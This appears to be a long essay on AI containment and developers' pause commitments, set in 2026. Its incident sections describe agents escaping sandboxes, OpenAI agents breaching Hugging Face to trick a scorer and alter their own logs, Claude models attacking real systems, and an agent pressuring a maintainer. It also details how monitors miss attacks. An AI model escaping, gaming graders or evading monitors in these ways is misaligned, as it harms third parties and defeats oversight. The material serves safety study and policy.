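A donor is not much like a guard, however. Most people already approve of giving to a children's charity, and it cost these donors at most a pound. A guard has orders to refuse, knows that he or she is talking to a machine that may have an interest in getting out, and may lose a career or worse over a mistake. A guard can also break off the conversation and ask a colleague. The policy experiments are a little closer to the guard's situation, since some participants started out opposed, but changing your mind about a policy in a paid survey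 is still far easier than breaking a rule you have promised to keep. A closer test would put trained guards under a standing order to refuse, tell them they were talking to an AI, and count how often they broke the order.

Other differences might make a guard easier to persuade than the participants were. The experimental conversations lasted 10 to 14 minutes, while a guard could talk to the same system every day for a year and come to rely on it. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. When they contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's influence on policy opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its influence on donations was no longer detectable. This fading is less reassuring for containment than for an election campaign, because a guard only has to stay persuaded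 long enough to open the door.

The models in these experiments also date from May 2026 or earlier and are not superintelligent. If they can already out-argue world champions in text, it would be unwise to make containment depend on one person's resolve. The study gives no reason to think that a group of guards with divided powers, short messages and time to check what they read would fail in the same way, but it also doesn't show that they could resist a far more capable system.

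### Why skeptics put trust before walls

People who accept these arguments mostly conclude that nobody should rely on containment when building a superintelligence, and that its makers should first have good reason to trust it uncontained. For Chalmers, this meant working on the values of early systems, since those systems might design their successors. He mentions proposals for AI with a mathematical proof that it, and anything it creates, will always keep benign values. He thought it optimistic to expect such a proof for the first of these systems, but considered it an ideal worth aiming for. Roman Yampolskiy, who later helped write the containment guidelines, took a harder line in 2012. Alfonseca and colleagues quote him as saying that an AI should not leave its box under any circumstances.

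The mathematical limit on verifying containment also applies to verifying trustworthiness. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to every property that depends on what a program computes, provided some programs have the property and others lack it. Having benign values, if anyone could define it precisely, would be such a property. So a skeptic who rejects containment because no checker is perfect cannot consistently demand a perfect checker of values. Gumbau Mezquita accepts this consequence and concludes that only narrow systems, which have stopped changing in any way that matters, can have a lasting safety certificate.

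Melo and colleagues and CSER share a more hopeful reading. Engineers could design a particular system from the start so that people can prove properties of it, which would avoid the problem of judging an arbitrary system. Nobody has yet done this for a system with anything like general intelligence. Those who doubt that it will happen in time are left with not building such systems, and some want governments to enforce that.

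## The case for containment as one safeguard among several

Most companies that build the leading models, and many safety researchers, expect containment to fail sometimes but still want it. A barrier that stops nine attempts in ten would give little protection against a superintelligence, but it is worth having against today's models because even an attempt that gets through may take longer, do less damage or be detected. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* follows this approach, which engineers call defense in depth. It concludes from the growing number of incidents that preventing harm is not enough, and adds a separate research area on helping society withstand failures and misuse.

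### How the layers fit together

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes the company's layers of safeguards in detail. It assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which was Anthropic's most capable model when the report came out on April 7. Staff were already using the model as an agent for coding and research, so it had access to many things it could damage.

Suppose Mythos Preview tried to copy its own weights to an outside computer. During training and testing, it works in sandboxes that should give it no general access to Anthropic's machines. If it got out of one, it would still need access to the weights, and a second employee has to approve that access. A limit on outgoing traffic would make sending several terabytes slow and easier to notice. An older model, Claude Opus 4.6, also reads much of what Mythos Preview writes and does inside the company, and researchers look at the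 most suspicious cases. If they find something serious, staff begin incident response, in which they undo what the model did, search for similar actions and close the gap.

Most of this monitoring happens after the AI has acted. That is good enough for a bad code change, which an engineer can reverse later, but nobody can recall model weights once they have been copied out of the developer's systems. Anthropic therefore calls after-the-fact monitoring unsuitable for irreversible actions, which need a barrier that blocks them.

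Anthropic defends late monitoring partly by arguing that a misbehaving model would probably give the company more than one chance to catch it. If a model has n good opportunities and attacks at each one with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. For large n, this peaks at about 37 percent, when p = 1/n. So at least 63 percent of the time, the model either never attacks or attacks at least twice. But that 63 percent includes the cases with no attack. At p = 1/n, a model that attacks at all does so only once in about 58 percent of cases, and a lower p makes a single attack even more likely among models that attack.

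### What independence is worth

The barriers in most real systems are only partly independent, and even a small shared weakness removes most of the benefit of having several. Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten overall, but there is a 1 percent chance of a flaw that defeats all of them at once. The chance that all three fail is then about 1.07 percent, nearly eleven times the one in a thousand for independent barriers. A fourth barrier with the same weakness would only reduce it to 1.01 percent, so the builder would do better to look for the shared flaw.

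Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor Claude, and these monitors might share its blind spots or even cover for it. Anthropic researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts, many of them chosen without relying on a model's scores, and found that the monitors had missed few important problems. Anthropic also staged situations in which a Claude monitor might be inclined to overlook another Claude's bad behavior, and saw nothing concerning. However, these trials were small and not very realistic, and another Claude model did most of the grading, so the grader might have shared the monitor's blind spots. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a trend among leading developers toward using AI to oversee AI, and warns that people may struggle to verify such oversight.

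Another shared weakness is reliance on secrecy. Anthropic's monitoring works partly because the model does not know where the gaps are. A staff member from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent three weeks attacking the monitors. The monitors caught 14 of 15 groups of attacks that AI models had devised, but almost none that used the best human strategy. Their success against the AI-devised attacks therefore depends on the model not learning or discovering that strategy.

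Within a single layer, multiplying the probabilities works against the defender, because every step has to succeed. For monitoring to stop anything, the monitor has to detect the problem, a filter has to keep the alert, a researcher has to read it and someone has to act. If each step works nine times in ten, all four work only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). At Anthropic, one of the monitors flags about 1 percent of the internal traffic it checks, or 10,000 cases in every million. A filter discards 95 percent of those, leaving 500, and researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. When staff hid five mock attacks in a day's traffic, the filtering stage passed on four.

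### Project Glasswing and the two-tier release

Restricting access limits how many people can misuse a model or let it leak. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a selected group of companies instead of the public. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was concerned the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely that year. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

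Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June 2. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards, so the restriction could only provide temporary protection. Its usefulness depended on repairing flaws during that time, and Anthropic described checking, reporting and patching them as the bottleneck.

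The same announcement added about 150 organizations, each of which had to meet security requirements first. Wider access helps more defenders but also creates more places where an outsider could get in. If each organization independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an intrusion, the chance of at least one would rise from about 5 percent with 50 organizations to about 18 percent with 200.

Anthropic also wrote on June 2 that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, saying that after months of work its safeguards were now robust enough. The model's filters are separate AI systems called classifiers, which pass flagged requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8.

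Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably gets around the safeguards, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a brief test. Anthropic thought ruling out such methods was probably impossible. It aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could detect and stop them before anyone used them on a large scale.

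That same month, a bypass prompted the US export controls that took both models offline. They returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 percent of cases, according to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026). This is a good repair, but the figure covers only one known technique, and someone who keeps trying it may eventually succeed, so the classifier still needs monitoring as a backup.

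Anthropic has kept the two tiers of access. Anyone can use Fable, while organizations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research apply for Mythos through verification programs (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

### What companies put in writing

Anthropic's report is unusually detailed. Outsiders who want to compare companies mostly have to rely on the companies' published safety plans. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of these plans on 65 weighted criteria, from 0 percent for something a plan never mentions to 100 percent for an exemplary commitment. Plans earned less for wording such as "we may consider" than for "we will". On containment, which here mostly means securing the model weights, the graders looked for precise measures at each level of model capability, proof that the measures would be sufficient,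 and verification by outsiders.

Amazon scored highest, at 74 percent, partly because it gave nearly three pages of detail, including specific encryption standards. Microsoft scored 49 percent, Anthropic and OpenAI 40 percent each, and Meta 10 percent. Naver and xAI scored zero. Anthropic and OpenAI described their measures for less capable models in detail but were much vaguer about those for more dangerous models.

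The companies described their measures more often than they verified them. Amazon scored 50 percent for verifying some of its measures with formal methods, which are mathematical checks, while eight of the twelve companies scored 10 percent or less. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described substantial outside verification, and each scored 25 percent for it.

These scores measure documents, so a company with excellent but unpublished security would score badly, and one that ignored its own plan could score well. Some of the documents have also changed since. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its graded plan with one that moved away from promising to pause unilaterally.

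Still, no company in the study committed to a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1 percent. Without such figures, outsiders cannot estimate the combined risk by multiplying the failure rates of the separate layers. The plans were weakest on showing that a model would not act against its owner, with a median score of 6 percent. The graders suggest that containment scored better than safeguards against misuse because security teams could borrow from established cybersecurity practice.

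### The cost in usefulness

Restrictions also get in the way of harmless work. When Anthropic released version 5.1 of both models in September 2026, it published their test results in one table. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) pointed out that Fable lost 5.1 points to its cyber safeguards on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, even though the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity. In June Anthropic had said that Fable's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but biologists got the weaker model for most questions in their field.

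Customers can leave if the restrictions annoy them enough. One founder told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that version 5.1 would intervene 85 percent less often on medical or biology questions and roughly 60 percent less often on cybersecurity for some users.

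This change may or may not have weakened the safeguard. Anthropic could remove many interventions without letting more harmful requests through if the classifiers had become better at telling researchers from attackers. But if Anthropic had only made them more lenient, some additional harmful requests would get through too. Determining which happened would require comparing the share of harmful requests the classifiers blocked before and after the change, because the number of interventions doesn't show this.

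Monitoring reduces customers' privacy. In June Anthropic began keeping all traffic on these models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. By September it was offering businesses protections that it called equivalent to keeping no data, while still policing misuse.

Competition can also loosen safeguards when companies' safety plans allow it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's plans let each company judge its safeguards against what its rivals do. Anthropic reasoned that if another developer already had an equally dangerous model without equivalent protection, lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. That may be true for one company, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest.

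### Whether layers breed false confidence

A long list of safeguards can make people careless. Engineers who trust the monitor may give an agent wider access, while the people running the monitor may assume the sandbox will hold. Suppose a new safeguard halves the chance that an attempt at misbehavior succeeds, and the company responds by giving the agent three times as many opportunities to misbehave. If the agent is just as likely to try at each opportunity, the expected number of successful attempts rises by 50%.

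Something similar may already be happening. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as the company intended. Yet Anthropic judged the overall risk to be higher than for earlier models, though still very low. Mythos Preview was more capable, and staff let it work more autonomously. The safeguards may not be why they allowed this, but the model's better behavior did not by itself make the company safer.

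Defenders of layering reply that a company can avoid false confidence by crediting each layer only with what tests have shown. Anthropic does some of this. It admits that it never evaluated the sandboxes and blocking classifiers around its most autonomous internal agents against the dangers in its report. It also thinks Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of them, as it had with earlier versions. Anthropic still expects these safeguards to make an attempt slightly less likely to succeed and harder to hide. It rates both its monitoring and its security measures as weak protection against the model copying itself out. For that danger, it relies more on its judgment that the model is unlikely to try and that the harm would be limited if it did.

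A failed layer can also limit the damage, as the defenders claim. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own attack tests on version 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker model that the safeguards substitute, not the most capable one.

This is a good reply when people can repair the damage and learn from it. It is much weaker for irreversible actions, where the first failure may do the serious damage. Before giving an agent the means to take such an action, a company would need a barrier that blocks the action and has been tested against a model at least as capable as the agent.

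## How containment has held up in practice

During 2026, AI agents under test repeatedly reached computers and people that their developers had meant to keep them away from. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published long accounts of what went wrong. These cases are evidence of which parts of today's containment fail first and how long a failure can go unnoticed. They can't settle whether containment would hold a superintelligence, because none of the models was one.

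### The Mythos Preview sandbox test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of an early version of the model. A simulated user gave the model a sandboxed computer and told it to try to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The sandbox was meant to allow access to only a few chosen services, but the model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher. It then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites without being asked.

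The sandbox failed, but the computer that the model controlled was separate from the system that ran the model and held its weights. The model showed no ability to reach the weights or any of Anthropic's internal systems. Anthropic therefore does not regard the test as a full escape from containment. That is fair, but the model's instructions were to leave the sandbox and send a message, so the test provides little evidence of how well the weights would have withstood a deliberate attempt to copy them.

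Outside testers also put an early version of the model into sandboxes of varying quality. It was very good at escaping those with known flaws or configuration mistakes, but it found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. This supports the view that good construction matters, but the model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could produce, so a longer attempt might have gone further.

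Anthropic reviewed the model for 24 hours before staff began using it widely on February 24, but the review did not reveal how reckless the model could be. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) concludes that developers should rely less on tests before deployment and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. It notes that in about 29 percent of the transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioral tests, the model privately considered that it might be in a test, which makes its good conduct there less informative. But live monitoring helps only if someone acts on the alarm, and in June staff at OpenAI let a test continue after an alarm.

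### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious known failure began during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI was running it on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype, which did most of the damage. Each agent had its own sandbox with no direct internet access, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for downloading software. The agents reached the internet through flaws in that service, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

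| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed and did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Left one another messages on the shared service, and reached the internet by May 26 | An internal team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator-level control of the service | An alert led responders to the evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
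| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it went down | Staff found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and restarted the evaluations on July 7 |
| July 8 | Reached the internet again | OpenAI did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 17 | | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected |
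| July 19 | Broke into part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity |
| July 20–21 | | OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, told the company, and went public the next day |

Members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act before the month was out.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and responders traced the activity to the right evaluation. The response failed at the last step, the decision whether to stop. A week later, staff repaired the flaws they had found and restarted the tests, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand what the messages between agents meant. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner, according to Axios'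 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*.

Any human team would have struggled to follow activity on this scale. According to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the improvised message board between July 7 and 13. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that they exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

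Earlier writers on containment would have recognized both weaknesses in this enclosure. Babcock and colleagues wanted simultaneous tests kept apart, and Lampson wanted every program that a confined program calls to be confined or trusted. OpenAI in effect trusted the download service. The incident therefore shows that a company with a great deal of money and expertise built a poor enclosure while describing it as highly isolated, but not that a well-built enclosure fails. Patching alone would not have secured it, because the software's maker didn't know about some of the flaws the agents exploited.

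The break-in at OpenAI itself is more worrying for the security of weights than the Mythos test. The agents gained administrator-level control of part of the company's research cloud and changed its network settings. They could also read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the cybersecurity monitoring tool's sensors. An intruder who administers the network might be able to raise the bandwidth cap meant to slow a theft of the weights, though this access is not the same as having them.

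### Reduced safeguards and an unreleased model

OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from carrying out cyberattacks so that it could measure the models' maximum capabilities. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. This suggests that ordinary customers were much less likely to see such behavior. It also means that the test environment needed the strongest containment, because it had the fewest other safeguards.

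OpenAI (2026) described the prototype as an internal research model that it never intended to release, so safety checks tied to a public launch would never have applied to it.

OpenAI's first explanation of the agents' motive, that they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the test's solutions, was also incomplete. METR and Redwood Research, a group that studies how to control AI systems, found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could trick it into accepting those answers as honest work. Some of them tried to alter the records of their own actions. OpenAI found that these attempts never affected the logs its graders and monitors used, which is what Babcock and colleagues had required of a container.

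METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and took no payment. Their investigation mostly covered July 7 to 13, and OpenAI's own handling of the incident was outside its scope. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff let the evaluation continue on June 27. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack, to read the material. They do not think it deceived them, but they cannot confirm this.

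Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, told Axios in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that focusing only on securing test environments was a "losing battle", because agents would be much more capable in six months. She wants developers to stop producing models that try so hard to cheat. That would help however secure the test environments are. Her prediction about securing them is less certain, since the agents at OpenAI got out through a shared service that a stricter design would have left out.

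### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI began shutting down ExploitGym on July 20 and stopped all training and use of the prototype on July 25. Finding everything that needed to stop took time, even inside one company. Responders reported on July 23 that they had shut down all work using the prototype's family of models, but they found and shut down another version on July 29. OpenAI also delayed its next major model, Astra.

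The company now runs high-risk code in sandboxes with two separate layers of network controls, so that one failure should not open a path to the internet. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all work in which models can use tools. The monitors should notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, they are supposed to pause the activity.

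OpenAI believes this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That would be a modest improvement, since staff had an alert two weeks before. The new rule about pausing is probably more important, because responders now need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas in June they needed a reason to stop it. The rule still depends on people following it under pressure to finish their research, and OpenAI was still developing a system to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

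The day before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, it said it had paused a different pre-release model for leaving its sandbox and posting to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

### Connections that nobody had closed

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and reports three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models did not have to defeat a sandbox, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the testing company that had set up the environments, had left the internet connection open. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access.

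In the most alarming case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. The model then used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic was able to reach only two of the affected organizations, and neither had noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta had confirmed a similar case, which also happened after Irregular mistakenly left internet access open.

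These failures support the case for layered containment, because the tests had hardly more than one layer. Anthropic concedes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on the configuration of the test environment. Nobody had checked that the environment was sealed, and no monitor was ready to intervene. Anthropic has since added a classifier that blocks escape attempts in real time, and now asks testing partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

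A second layer of containment can fail for the same reason as the first. In July, Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers replayed the incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. They also gave the original transcript to one of the company's new after-the-fact monitors, which missed the attack because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. However, the monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior in Anthropic's tests.

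AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in which AISI deliberately gave agents internet access. In 10 of those runs, agents took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The sandbox held in the sense that no agent attacked AISI's own systems, but it was never meant to protect people the agents could reach over the internet. The unauthorized activity began on July 25, and AISI noticed it three days later through general security monitoring. Staff then ended every run within about an hour.

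In the most serious attempt, an agent wrote malicious code for a public software project, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused. This is rare evidence of how people respond to an AI that is trying to get past them. The maintainer had time to examine the code and no obligation to keep talking, which are ordinary protections that the AI-box games leave out. But one refusal does not show that people can resist a superintelligence, and AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented success.

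### Schneier on virtual machines

A virtual machine is software that imitates a whole computer, so a program inside it should be able to affect only the imitation. Developers often use one as a sandbox. The security writer Bruce Schneier wrote "It won't work" about using one to contain an AI agent (*Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier on Security, September 4, 2026).

Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits tested whether a preview version of GPT-5.6-Cyber could escape a common type of virtual machine. SC Media's *AI agent repeatedly escapes virtual machine in security test* reports that it did, and that it escaped again each time the surrounding software was updated. Even promptly patching an ordinary virtual machine may therefore not be enough to contain an AI agent.

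The verdict should not extend to every virtual machine. Trail of Bits recommends specialized ones such as Firecracker, whose builders left out most features to give attackers less to exploit. According to a passage quoted by one of Schneier's readers, the agent froze a Firecracker machine but did not escape, though it might have with more time. This is only one result, but it is consistent with the Mythos tests, in which a better-built sandbox also held. OpenAI's emergency measures in July required stripped-down virtual machines of this general kind.

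### Stuxnet and the missing evidence on air gaps

All the environments that failed in 2026 had some connection to the outside, intended or accidental. None was a purpose-built air-gapped facility, so the strongest form of containment remains publicly untested against a modern AI agent.

Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the standard example of a defeated air gap. The control systems at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant had no internet connection, and the worm most likely reached them on USB drives that people carried in. It changed the speed of the plant's centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings, and by outside estimates it ruined about a thousand centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has officially acknowledged responsibility.

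Stuxnet confirms the danger of hand-carried data and also shows that staff cannot respond to a problem their instruments hide. It is weaker evidence about AI. The attackers worked from outside, with government resources and years to prepare, and only needed to get a program in. An AI inside an air-gapped building would have to get something out, perhaps without help, although people would regularly carry its results out of the building.

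The published cases also give no reliable failure rate, because successful containment is rarely reported and breaches can go unnoticed. Anthropic has published some evidence of success. In recent evaluations of pre-release models run in its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no further incidents as severe as the four Anthropic had disclosed. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged, so the search may have missed incidents that Claude fails to recognize. To estimate how often a barrier fails, outsiders would need to know how many serious attempts it stopped and how many got through.

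## The case for leaving the decision to developers

In the worst containment failures of 2026, there was evidence of trouble on the developer's computers before anyone outside the company knew. People who would let developers decide when to stop begin with this fact. A company's staff see the test results and the agents' logs first, and they know how they trained the model. They can also shut it down the same afternoon, without persuading a court or a government department.

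### A pause that outsiders heard about afterward

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives the company's own account of such a decision. OpenAI had let some staff use a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, but this one often kept trying. In one case, it spent an hour getting past its sandbox and then posted to GitHub, although its instructions were to post only to Slack, a workplace chat service. In another, it tried to get other systems' private solutions and worked around a check that had blocked its first attempt.

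OpenAI had not tested for this behavior before deployment. The company paused access to the model, and staff turned the failures into new tests. They found that OpenAI's models became worse at remembering instructions during long runs, so they trained this one to remember them better. They also built a monitor that can pause the session. It reviews the whole sequence of actions because each step can look harmless on its own. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity, including a command that timed out but would otherwise have ended every process the model was allowed to end on its machine.

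An outside official could hardly have made these repairs, because they required access to the transcripts and the ability to retrain the model. But OpenAI alone decided that the repairs were good enough. It published its account on July 20, after the pause had ended and several weeks after it had begun restoring access. Seeing the evidence first also doesn't guarantee a good decision. For example, on June 27 OpenAI's staff let the ExploitGym evaluation continue after an alarm.

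### How a conditional commitment works

A company that decides case by case whether to halt development may find a reason to continue every time. A conditional commitment, or if-then commitment, is supposed to settle the decision before the company is under pressure to continue. It has four parts: a capability threshold, a test for whether a model has reached it, the safeguards required once it has, and a requirement to stop if those safeguards are missing.

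A model reaches Anthropic's lower threshold for biological weapons if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. The tests include questions about biology and trials in real laboratories. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous answers and security against theft of the model's weights. If the company cannot have these safeguards ready in time, it has to delay the model.

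The test has to give warning before a model reaches the threshold, or the safeguards will arrive late. Anthropic's first policy measured the distance to the threshold in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with gains in efficiency. The warning was meant to come while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold, and the company was to test again whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. In the worst case, a model passes one test when it is just over a factor of six below the threshold. By the next test, its effective compute has grown fourfold, which leaves a factor of 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5, so the warning still comes in time.

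A safety margin is useful only if testers can measure how far a model is from the capability threshold. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its techniques could not predict capabilities with enough confidence to do this, and that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin. The company now had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, which is more flexible but leaves more to its own judgment.

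### The promise of 2023 and its end

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) restates the company's promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which says the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work falls behind. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

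In May 2024, sixteen companies, including these three, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below those thresholds. The commitments were voluntary, and most of the plans that followed were weaker. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the twelve published plans a median overall score of 18 percent, with Anthropic's the highest at 34 percent. Most companies left pausing to their own discretion, and it was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto.

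On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. RAND describes its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, as "currently not possible".

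The new policy adds the argument that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the least careful companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

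Ambiguous tests are a reason to err on the side of caution, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it activated stricter safeguards without being sure it needed them. They don't explain why it had to drop its commitment to halt development. The impossibility of some safeguards is a more persuasive reason, because a company that had promised them would eventually have had to halt indefinitely or break its word. Anthropic could instead have defined the later safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but admitting the problem was more honest.

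*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word anyway. Some concluded that no company's safety commitments were worth anything. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, disagreed about whether earlier writing on if-then commitments had promised a pause regardless of what rivals did. Either way, a company that can rewrite its promise when keeping it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little to rely on. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, and a company can reduce its exposure by promising less.

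### What the companies promise now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still current in early December, contains two promises to delay. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost or that double the pace of AI progress. Doubling is a demanding standard because progress compounds. If the normal pace multiplies effective training power by 9 in a year, twice that pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

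Anthropic's first promise applies if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In that case, Anthropic "will delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If its lead is three months and its rivals keep working, the delay can last about three months at most. Under the second promise, if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.

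Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, where the pressure to continue is greatest. Anthropic says only that it "would strongly consider pausing" in that case. In April it added a statement that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but it already had that freedom.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether to go ahead. If they justify going ahead largely by citing the risks that other companies' systems already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must also approve. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and staff can report violations anonymously. These are real checks, and few companies have described anything comparable. Seven of the twelve frameworks in the 2025 comparison contained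 nothing about internal audit. But nobody outside Anthropic can use these checks to force the company to stop.

OpenAI's wording is firmer. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" of a model that reaches a Critical level of danger until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework focuses on deployment. It requires a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, before the external launch of a model that reaches a critical capability. In September 2025 the company extended this review to large-scale internal use of models that could greatly speed up AI research.

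### When companies stopped of their own accord

OpenAI's framework had its most public test in August 2026. The company had preliminary evidence that its next major model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it said it would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A White House official said OpenAI had told the administration about the delay voluntarily.

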